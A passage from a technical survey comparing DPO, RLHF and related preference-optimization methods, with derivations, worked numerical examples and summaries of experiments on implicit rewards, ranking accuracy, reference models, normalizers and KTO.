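Their example for the second row uses the same one-parameter family, with rewards $(1,1,0)$ and equally frequent comparisons. A and B are equally good, so the DPO loss is symmetric in $\theta$ and has its minimum at $\theta=0$. DPO therefore leaves the policy uniform for every $\beta$, and the bad answer C keeps its probability of 1/3. At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF raises $J$ from 0.667 to 0.890 by moving $\theta$ to about 10 or $-10$, where the policy almost always gives the same good answer.

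The result reverses if the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. A reward model limited to multiples of $(1,-1,0)$ learns a constant reward from these comparisons. Reinforcement learning on that reward returns the reference policy, whereas DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the Gibbs policy.

Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy during training, changes the weights in the projection. Shi and colleagues found numerically that online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF when the reward and policy classes are too small in the same way. In another example, where the reward class was adequate, online DPO reached the same suboptimal policy as offline DPO.

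They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with another model serving as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with a weak policy and a perfect reward, but worse with a full policy and a weak reward model. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. Freezing half a network is a severe restriction, so the experiment supports the direction of the effects but gives little evidence of their size in ordinary training.

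Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely than the reward class to be too small in practice, because the optimal policy is harder to represent. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how well the possible continuations would turn out. Its target therefore combines the reward with the reference model's predictions about everything that could follow.

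The harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. DPO's bound falls faster as $n$ grows, so the reward model's advantage is guaranteed only up to a certain number of comparisons, which is about a million if $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, ignoring constants.

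### A simple reward as a shortcut

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument from the same asymmetry in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Fitting a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it uses the same human comparisons as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. They prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards (with a reference policy, their proof also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum). In practice, however, the method with a separate reward model usually works better.

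To study the gap, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts in two ways, using the same starting model, preference data and optimizer. They trained one model on the human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked best and worst. The second method did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the difference was about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data.

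Their explanation is that judging is often easier than generating. Recognizing a good path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all policies.

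Several results fit this account:

- Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones, so judging summaries does seem to be the easier task.
- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second route barely improved its results, which counts against the idea that the extra samples merely make optimization easier.
- For two-word summaries, where generating is hardly more complex than judging, the second route's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.
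- The advantage disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. To score a summary this way, a reward model has to know the reference text, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it.

The last two tests are the most persuasive because Swamy and colleagues designed them to make the gap vanish, and it did. But they don't distinguish this explanation from one based on a restricted policy class, because a policy that writes two words also has far fewer distributions to represent.

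Swamy and colleagues treat the gap as statistical, so it should close with enough data, but in Gopalan and colleagues' example it remains even with unlimited data.

### Are large networks close to unrestricted?

One possible objection is that this problem matters for models with one parameter but not for models with billions. Preference datasets contain far fewer responses than a large network has weights. If the gradients of those responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, a small change to the weights can produce any set of small changes to the log-probabilities. The network is then effectively tabular on the training pairs.

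I think the reply is right about the training pairs, and it suggests that much of what goes wrong in ordinary DPO runs comes from too little data and poor generalization. But it doesn't show that the policy class contains the Gibbs policy, because matching that policy requires the right probability for every response to every prompt. Developers also often train small adapters or stop after a single epoch, so they can reach only a small subset of the policies the network could represent.

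*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) shows that a low DPO loss does not guarantee a good ranking, even when the model class can rank any given pair correctly. Every network in the class may give almost equal scores to two nearly synonymous responses. A model that scores them exactly equally then has nearly the lowest possible DPO loss without learning which is better. The proof relies on such pairs, whose order rarely matters much, so it is a weak reason to worry about practical training. The paper restores the guarantee by requiring a minimum margin between scores.

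Based on the projection formula, a researcher could test more directly whether the policy class contains the Gibbs policy. They could generate preference labels from a known reward function, so that the true probabilities are available, and build two datasets that cover the same pairs in different proportions. They would then train a policy on each dataset with DPO, using increasing amounts of data. If the class contains the Gibbs policy, the two policies should converge and their excess loss on held-out pairs should go to zero. Otherwise, the loss should level off above zero, and the two policies should usually remain different. Poor optimization could produce similar results, so the researcher would want to repeat the test with longer training and larger networks.

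Swamy and colleagues' comparison across dataset sizes is a partial version of this test. It stops at the size of one human-labelled dataset, and a constant gap up to that size could come from too little data or from a policy class that is too small.

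## Reading a reward from a policy that is not optimal

The implicit reward matches the human reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only when the policy is optimal. Training usually stops before the policy gets there, often after a single pass over the data. This is a problem even when the network could represent the optimal policy.

An imperfect reference adds a second difficulty. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, let

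$$d_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

be the log-odds that a policy gives the winner. DPO's loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})\big)$, so it depends on how far the log-odds have risen since the start. But users receive text sampled from $\pi_\theta$ alone, and there the winner is the more likely response only if $d_\theta$ is positive.

### How a pair loses its weight

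In this notation, a pair's weight in DPO's gradient is $\sigma\big(-\beta(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})\big)$, which shrinks roughly exponentially as $d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}}$ grows. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example of what they call premature satisfaction, with $\beta=1$ and reference log-odds of −3, so the loser starts out 20 times as likely as the winner. By the time training has raised the log-odds to −1, the weight has dropped to 0.119 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the loser is still 2.7 times as likely as the winner.

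At $\beta=0.1$, a more common setting, the same pair would be fine, since its weight would still be 0.43 when the two responses became equally likely. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, so the reference log-odds between long responses can be much further from zero. If they start at −50, the weight falls to 0.007 by the time the responses are equally likely.

The weight can also approach zero because the loser's probability has fallen sharply. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the log-probability has fallen by 50 for the loser and by 10 for the winner. The margin is then 4 and the weight 0.018, so the pair contributes almost nothing, although the winner is now 22,000 times less likely than before. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the loser's contribution to the margin, which delays this saturation and keeps the updates to the winner larger for longer. The effect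 is least reliable in runs where ordinary DPO saturates little.

### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of trained models, which is the share of pairs for which $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The accuracy of the implicit reward is instead based on log-ratios, so it counts a pair as correct when $d_\theta>d_{\text{ref}}$.

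They compared the achieved figure with an idealized one. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the winner and their choices follow Bradley-Terry, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF has log-odds

$$d^*=d_{\text{ref}}+\frac1\beta\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this is positive. It can be below 100 percent because a large $\beta$ keeps the optimum close to a reference that ranks some pairs in the wrong order. The table gives percentages on the AlpacaFarm validation set for four open models, two of them trained with DPO. The idealized figures are medians over a range of $\beta$.

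| Model | Achieved | Idealized | Achieved, length-adjusted | Idealized, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The unadjusted scores are below 50 percent partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, and a longer response has a lower probability. The idealized scores are probably too high because Chen and colleagues use the recorded votes as $\alpha$ and replace a unanimous vote with a share just below 1, which treats a preference as nearly certain whenever a small panel happens to agree. Correcting for either effect seems unlikely to close a 40-point gap.

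Changes in the rankings were tracked while GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B were trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

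The loss formula explains why. DPO's loss falls steadily as $d_\theta$ rises, so a pair is in the right order exactly when its loss is at most the value at $d_\theta=0$:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\beta d_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair falls below 0.693 if the reference is indifferent, 0.127 if the reference's log-odds for the preferred response are −20, and 0.007 if they are −50. A run that lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.5 has improved on its training objective, but it may have reversed very few of the pairs that the reference ranked badly wrong.

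More recent models show the same pattern. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured a ranking accuracy of 55.9 percent on the evaluation pairs.

Ranking accuracy is a diagnostic, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. In their Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and the GPT-4-judged win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to those of the reference model. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

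### Does DPO require an optimum that ranks correctly?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, draw a stronger conclusion from wrong rankings. They hold that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the RLHF optimum itself makes the human-preferred response the more likely one in every pair. With $\Delta r=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$, the optimum has log-odds $d^*=d_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, so their condition is

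$$d_{\text{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

A pair with reference log-odds of −3, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$ violates this condition. The optimal log-odds are $-3+1/0.5=-1$, so the RLHF optimum is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the losing response as the winning one, compared with 20 times for the reference policy.

DPO's derivation still holds. It substitutes $\beta(d^*-d_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward gap, which correctly gives a gap of $0.5\times(-1+3)=1$ and a preference probability of $\sigma(1)\approx0.731$. Bradley-Terry describes how people choose between two responses and does not require the policy to be more likely to write the preferred one.

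The two objectives also share their optimum. If people choose the winner 73.1 percent of the time, DPO's expected loss on this pair is

$$-0.731\log\sigma\big(0.5(d+3)\big)-0.269\log\sigma\big(-0.5(d+3)\big),$$

which is smallest at $d=-1$. The loss there is 0.582, and it rises to 0.605 at $d=0$. With an unrestricted policy class, Bradley-Terry preferences and enough comparisons, DPO and RLHF therefore agree whether or not the condition holds.

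Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution is valid whatever the sign of $d^*$. They attribute the disagreement to the objectives instead, and their proof constructs a policy with slightly higher log-odds than the RLHF optimum and a lower DPO loss. But this calculation assumes that $y_w$ always wins. Under that assumption, the loss in the example does fall, from 0.313 at $d=-1$ to 0.201 at $d=0$, and keeps falling however large $d$ becomes.

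DPO can also overshoot the RLHF optimum on pairs that satisfy the condition. If the reference log-odds were 0, the RLHF optimum would be at 2, and labels that all favored the same response would still push DPO past it. So the disagreement in the proof comes from the problem of unanimous votes that Azar and colleagues had already described, and does not depend on the sign of $d^*$. The other half of the proof, which derives agreement between DPO and RLHF when the condition holds, assumes labels in Bradley-Terry proportions.

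The paper does establish that perfect training can leave the worse response more likely than the better one, under RLHF as well as DPO. This follows from $J$, which weighs reward against departure from the reference, and the formula of Chen and colleagues already implied it. In the example, lowering $\beta$ below 1/3 would be enough to make the better response more likely.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5 percent of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged 0.20, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02. If the reward scores were on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would choose the better response 50.5 percent of the time at that gap. The scores are therefore probably not on that scale, and the violation rate depends on how the rewards are scaled.

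A rough calculation suggests that rescaling would reduce the rate but not eliminate it. The calculation assumes the reference log-odds are normally distributed with this spread and a mean that reproduces the 45.5 percent. If every reward gap matched a 75 percent preference, about 37 percent of pairs would violate the condition. If every gap matched a 99 percent preference, about 14 percent would. This also helps explain why Chen and colleagues, who treat unanimous votes as near-certain, find much higher idealized accuracies.

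### Paying the policy to rank correctly

Yang and colleagues' repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds $\gamma$ times the average log-odds $d_\pi$ of the training pairs to $J$. Differentiating $\gamma\log\pi$ with respect to $\pi$ gives $\gamma/\pi$, so inverse probabilities appear in the condition for the optimum. CPO replaces the unknown optimal probabilities in these terms with those of the reference and trains on

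$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})-m\big),\qquad m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

In the example, the optimal log-odds become $-1+2m$, so any $m$ above 0.5 makes the better response more likely. CPO optimizes a different objective from the original RLHF one. Its objective rewards correct ranking in itself, so it also enforces mistaken labels.

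The probabilities of whole responses are too small to use directly in the formula for $m$. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. With $\gamma=0.25$, the value in the main experiments, two such responses would give a margin above $10^{29}$. With margins this large, every pair would keep its full weight indefinitely. A usable margin needs rescaled probabilities or a constant.

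On ordinary data the gains are modest. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and reported length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.6 percent for CPO, 25.1 for DPO and 25.9 for SimPO, which uses no reference model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, CPO scored 32.6 percent, DPO 28.9 and SimPO 30.0, with 90 percent confidence intervals of about two points either way.

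A second experiment, with deliberately bad references, tests the idea better. The reference was fine-tuned on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, and DPO or CPO was then run on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent, and CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. A poor reference hurts DPO, and a margin helps. These results do not depend on the disputed theorem, since slow progress on badly ranked pairs would also produce them.

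### Changing the reference

Yuan and colleagues also keep the reference from lowering a pair's weight, by ignoring the reference when it ranks the pair incorrectly. They replace $d_{\text{ref}}$ in DPO's loss with $\max(0,d_{\text{ref}})$. Their method is called HyPO but is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name. In the example with $\beta=1$, clipping raises the weight at log-odds of −1 from 0.119 to 0.731.

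Clipping also moves the optimum. In the pair with $\beta=0.5$, people choose the loser 27 percent of the time. For those labels the reference agrees with the choice, so its log-odds of 3 stay in the loss. Across both kinds of label, the policy's optimal log-odds are about 1.4 instead of −1, so the fitted policy is no longer the Gibbs policy for the original reference. Yuan and colleagues concede that clipping also removes a useful check when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

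With the same data and hyperparameters, clipping raised ranking accuracy from 55.9 to 60.4 percent, and the clipped model won 55.9 percent of direct comparisons with DPO. The full version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference and a fixed extra margin. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3 models. With clipping alone, the gain was 4.7 points, about half of the full gain.

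Yang and colleagues tested a clipped reference as a baseline, and it scored 23.9 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for CPO. They used a different judge from the one in their main comparison and reported no DPO score for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether clipping helped.

A stronger reference model ranks fewer pairs wrongly, but errors remain common. Yuan and colleagues measured log-odds on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the best version, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, ranked the rejected response higher in about 45 percent of pairs.

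Developers can also update the reference during training. Copying the current policy into the reference resets every margin to zero and every weight to one half. If each round reaches its optimum, the pair with log-odds of −3 moves to −1 after the first round and to 1 after the second. After $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is also the optimum of a single round with $\beta/k$. Updating therefore weakens the pull of the original model, and enough rounds remove it. What it offers over simply lowering $\beta$ is a fresh learning signal in each round.

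*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses a changing reference to train models on text and images in stages. The later stages include preferred responses to which the original reference assigned very low probability. With a fixed reference, the margins for these responses would grow until the gradient vanished. For text, Yuan and colleagues' comparison includes TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. Starting from the base Llama-3-8B, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.8 percent, against 24.3 percent for DPO. With the instruction-tuned version, the rates were 46.7 and 40.9 percent. On Mistral 7B the gains were only 2.3 and 1.4 points.

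Dropping the reference model altogether is riskier. SimPO, which has no reference model and trains on the average log-probability per token, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main settings. But *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on grade-school mathematics problems in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 38.2 percent when trained with SimPO and 49.8 percent when trained with DPO. With ORPO, which also has no reference model, it solved 53.9 percent, though the advantage over DPO was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

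### Implicit rewards as reward models

DPO produces an implicit reward, so a developer can use the trained policy to score new responses, for example to label more preference data. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin et al., 2024) found that the implicit reward generalizes worse than an explicit reward model, especially when the test data differ from the training data.

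The gap is surprising because both kinds of reward model can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to how each one computes a score. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal vector for the finished response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so raising the score of one raises the score of the other. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response.

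The simplest case has one-token responses and a frozen network, so training adjusts only a vector $W_v$ for each token $v$. The log-odds of the preferred response $y_w$ over the rejected response $y_l$ are $\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},h\rangle$, where $h$ is the network's vector for the prompt, because the normalizer of the token probabilities cancels. A gradient step on this pair therefore changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their original log-odds, so the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. The implicit reward model has 50 percent accuracy on such pairs however long it trains, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the network's vectors are well structured.

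With real sentences, a reward read from a policy can rank responses worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four handwritten responses of each kind, and tested them on paraphrases. Explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit ones ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but got about 2 percent of the paraphrased pairs right. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of others that would have been likely in the same place.

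They then trained six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
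| RewardMATH | Other mathematics data | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The third row is an exception to the claim that implicit rewards generalize worse. Sensitivity to wording explains why they do worse on paraphrases but not why they do better here, and Razin and colleagues do not identify the cause of this advantage.

They also show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, which rules out one possible explanation. A policy can separate correct from incorrect answers by a reward margin of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If that probability started at $10^{-20}$, the policy will still almost never produce a correct answer.

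As a test, they trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward model was correct on 99.3 percent of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit one, yet its policy never generated a valid cycle. This shows that difficulty in generating correct answers cannot by itself explain poor accuracy in recognizing them, though it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why two-stage training produces better policies.

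### Lower loss, lower win rate

Developers usually care about a policy's win rate against a fixed competitor. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines an objective as having win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective improves the win rate. DPO's loss lacks this property.

First, the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. This is why the earlier policy had the same loss as the optimum even though it wrote the worst of three responses 90 percent of the time.

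The second reason is that the loss measures how accurately the policy predicts people's choices, not how often it writes responses they like. Sampling fresh pairs from the policy would not change this. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, people prefer B to A 73.1 percent of the time, the reference is uniform, and $\beta=1$. The table shows the win rate against the reference.

| Probability of B | DPO loss on the pair | Win rate |
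|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (untrained) | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 0.731 (optimum) | 0.582 | 55.3% |
| 0.950 | 0.843 | 60.4% |

The last policy has the highest win rate but a worse loss than no training. This is partly deliberate, since DPO's target includes a penalty for moving away from the reference. But Zhang and Ranganath construct a case in which the loss improves but the win rate and the divergence from the reference do not. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

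RLHF does better in theory because, under Bradley-Terry, expected reward is a transformed win rate. Apart from the KL penalty, RLHF therefore optimizes a form of win rate directly. This advantage mostly did not appear in experiments that trained Pythia-2.8B on two preference datasets. The datasets were relabelled with a judge model so that the win rate each method should reach at its optimum could be calculated. Supervised training on the preferred responses and DPO with a strong penalty both came close to their predicted win rates, while RLHF fell well short of its own.

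An inaccurate reward model was not the reason, because giving the algorithm the judge's own preference probabilities made the results worse. Zhang and Ranganath then varied the judge, the value of $\beta$ and the transformation of the win rate. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34 to 70 percent. None of these choices reliably predicted the win rate, but the training loss did. Runs that optimized their objective more successfully generally won more often. They recommend running reinforcement learning with several random seeds, because an objective with the right optimum is of limited use if training doesn't reach it.

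## Where the normalizer cancels and where it does not

The normalizer cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from another's for the same prompt, so DPO never has to compute it. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) writes the normalizer as $Z_r(x;\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which shows that it depends on the prompt, the reward function and the reference policy. It also depends on $\beta$, but not on the response.

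Suppose a loss uses the weighted difference $a_1r_1-a_2r_2$ between the rewards of two responses. Writing each reward in terms of its own optimal policy leaves the term

$$a_1\beta_1\log Z_1-a_2\beta_2\log Z_2.$$

Apart from coincidences, this is zero only if both responses have the same prompt, reward function, reference, $\beta$ and weight. The loss must also depend on the rewards only through their difference.

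Changing the reference model between training stages is harmless if both responses in each pair use the same one. Wachi and colleagues train a model first for helpfulness and then for safety, using the helpful model as the reference in the second stage. The normalizer is different in that stage but still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within each pair.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that even this legitimate cancellation does harm. A loss without $Z(x)$, in their view, gives the model no reason to keep its probabilities calibrated, which leads to likelihood displacement. But the normalizer of DPO's implicit reward is

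$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1,$$

whatever the network's weights, so training cannot get it wrong. Probability moves to unseen responses because the data say nothing about them.

N-DPO, the proposed repair, penalizes changes in the total length-normalized probability of the two responses in a pair. This can conflict with the KL-regularized objective. In the three-response example, the combined probability of A and C falls from 0.7 under the reference to 0.413 at the optimum. The repair still helped in practice. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.0 percent with N-DPO and 21.7 percent with DPO. DPO also lowered the model's average on seven general benchmarks by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0.

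### Comparing scores across prompts

Developers often filter a dataset by reward score, keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts at once. The table adds a second prompt to the three-response example, again with $\beta=1$. The second prompt has two responses, D and E, and both are poor.

| Prompt | Response | π_ref | Reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.329 |
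| First | B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.671 |
| First | C | 0.2 | 0 | −1.329 |
| Second | D | 0.9 | −4 | −0.494 |
| Second | E | 0.1 | −2 | 1.506 |

The implicit reward ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, but it omits $\log Z$, which is 1.329 for the first prompt and −3.506 for the second. A filter that keeps the two responses with the highest implicit rewards selects E and B, whose true rewards average 0, while the best two responses, B and A, average 1.5.

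An explicit Bradley-Terry reward model has the same weakness, because its loss allows an arbitrary offset for each prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the preferred response to the second prompt scores far below the rejected response to the first. Centering subtracts each pair's mean, so both pairs become 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the problem.

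Centering subtracts each prompt's mean reward, which assumes that responses to different prompts are equally good on average. In the table, this gives B and E the same score of 1, although B is much better.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the harm from this assumption with six reward models. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent of responses with the highest reward scores. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, versus 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt lowered this average rating for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

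So the raw offsets contained useful information, even in the three models trained on pairwise comparisons. The loss does not constrain the offsets, but a network that applies the same features to every prompt can still learn useful ones. They were still far from ideal. Using the human ratings to choose how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing the order within prompts, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting that order as well would have added at most 0.055 more.

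Ratings can pin down the offset during training. For $n$ responses to a prompt, let $e_j$ be the score of response $j$ minus its rating, $\bar e$ the mean of these errors, and $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ the mean score and mean rating. The squared-error loss splits into

$$\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the offset, which the second term sets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with the second term intact, with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and without the term. The intact version selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than the shuffled version's and 0.12 higher than those of the version without the term. The version without the term was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt, so a standard reward-model benchmark would have scored the worse filter higher. It is less clear whether better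 filtering produces better models. A preliminary comparison of models fine-tuned on data filtered by raw and by centered scores found no difference.

For some purposes, centering is the right choice. Xu and colleagues train reward models for individual users, and want to learn from single responses that nobody has labelled. Their method adds the penalty

$$\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)}{2}\right)^2$$

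to the Bradley-Terry loss. It then fits an increasing curve for each user from scores to the probability of being a preferred response, and uses the confident predictions as labels. Without centering, training on these labels reduced accuracy for users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points. With centering, it increased accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Here the labels say whether a response would beat an alternative to the same prompt, so removing the prompt's overall level does little harm. A filter for absolute quality needs that level. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses essentially the same penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning.

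Another option is to have people compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model allows this. If scores follow normal distributions, such comparisons have larger reward gaps on average, which makes the labels more reliable. These comparisons would help an explicit reward model learn the offsets, but in DPO the two prompts' normalizers would no longer cancel.

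### Labels on single responses

A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down judges one response, so there is no second reward to subtract. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base on a psychological theory of gains and losses, compares the response with a reference point $z_0$ instead. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the losses are

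$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\ \text{for a good response},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell_\theta(y))\big)\ \text{for a bad one}.$$

Ideally, $z_0$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the prompt, which is the policy's average log-ratio. At the Gibbs policy, subtracting this average removes the normalizer exactly:

$$\beta\,\ell^*(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\left[r(x,y')\right].$$

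For response B, the left side is $0.671-0.205=0.466$, which matches its reward of 2 minus the expected reward of 1.534. This identity helps explain the reference point, but it does not mean that KTO maximizes $J$. When people's labels conflict, KTO's optimal policy with equal weights always produces the majority's choice, while the Gibbs policy keeps some probability on the other response.

Computing the KL divergence would require sampling from the policy during training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch of $n$ examples with the next example's response and uses

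$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),$$

where $y_{n+1}$ means $y_1$. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because people often chose them for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative.

The estimate is biased in both directions. Replacing negative batch averages with zero makes it too high. For example, averages of 0.2 and −0.2 then give a mean of 0.1 instead of 0. The policy may also learn to avoid bad responses whatever the prompt, which makes the estimate too low. All prompts in a batch share one value, while the exact values for the optimal policies in the table are 0.205 and 0.408, so the cancellation for each prompt is no longer exact.

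Setting $z_0$ to zero saves the extra computation but measures each response against the original model instead of the policy's current average. Suppose $\beta=1$ and training has raised log-ratios by about 2 for all responses. A good response with a log-ratio of 2 has the maximum gradient weight of 0.25 if $z_0=2$, but only 0.105 if $z_0=0$, as if the model had already learned to prefer it. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider zero acceptable if the reference has already had supervised training on the same good responses, because the estimate of $z_0$ then quickly approaches zero.

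In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing KTO's reference point lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 53.5 to 49.5 percent. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 49.0 percent, while scores on two other benchmarks barely changed. KTO without a reference point still outscored DPO on all four, so the reference point accounts for only part of KTO's advantage on these benchmarks.

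Unlike comparisons, single labels also contain information about prompt offsets. If a user rejects both D and E because both are bad, KTO pushes both down without learning that E is better. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) handles single responses by learning the normalizer as a separate function, which the next section covers.

### Conversations and tasks with several turns

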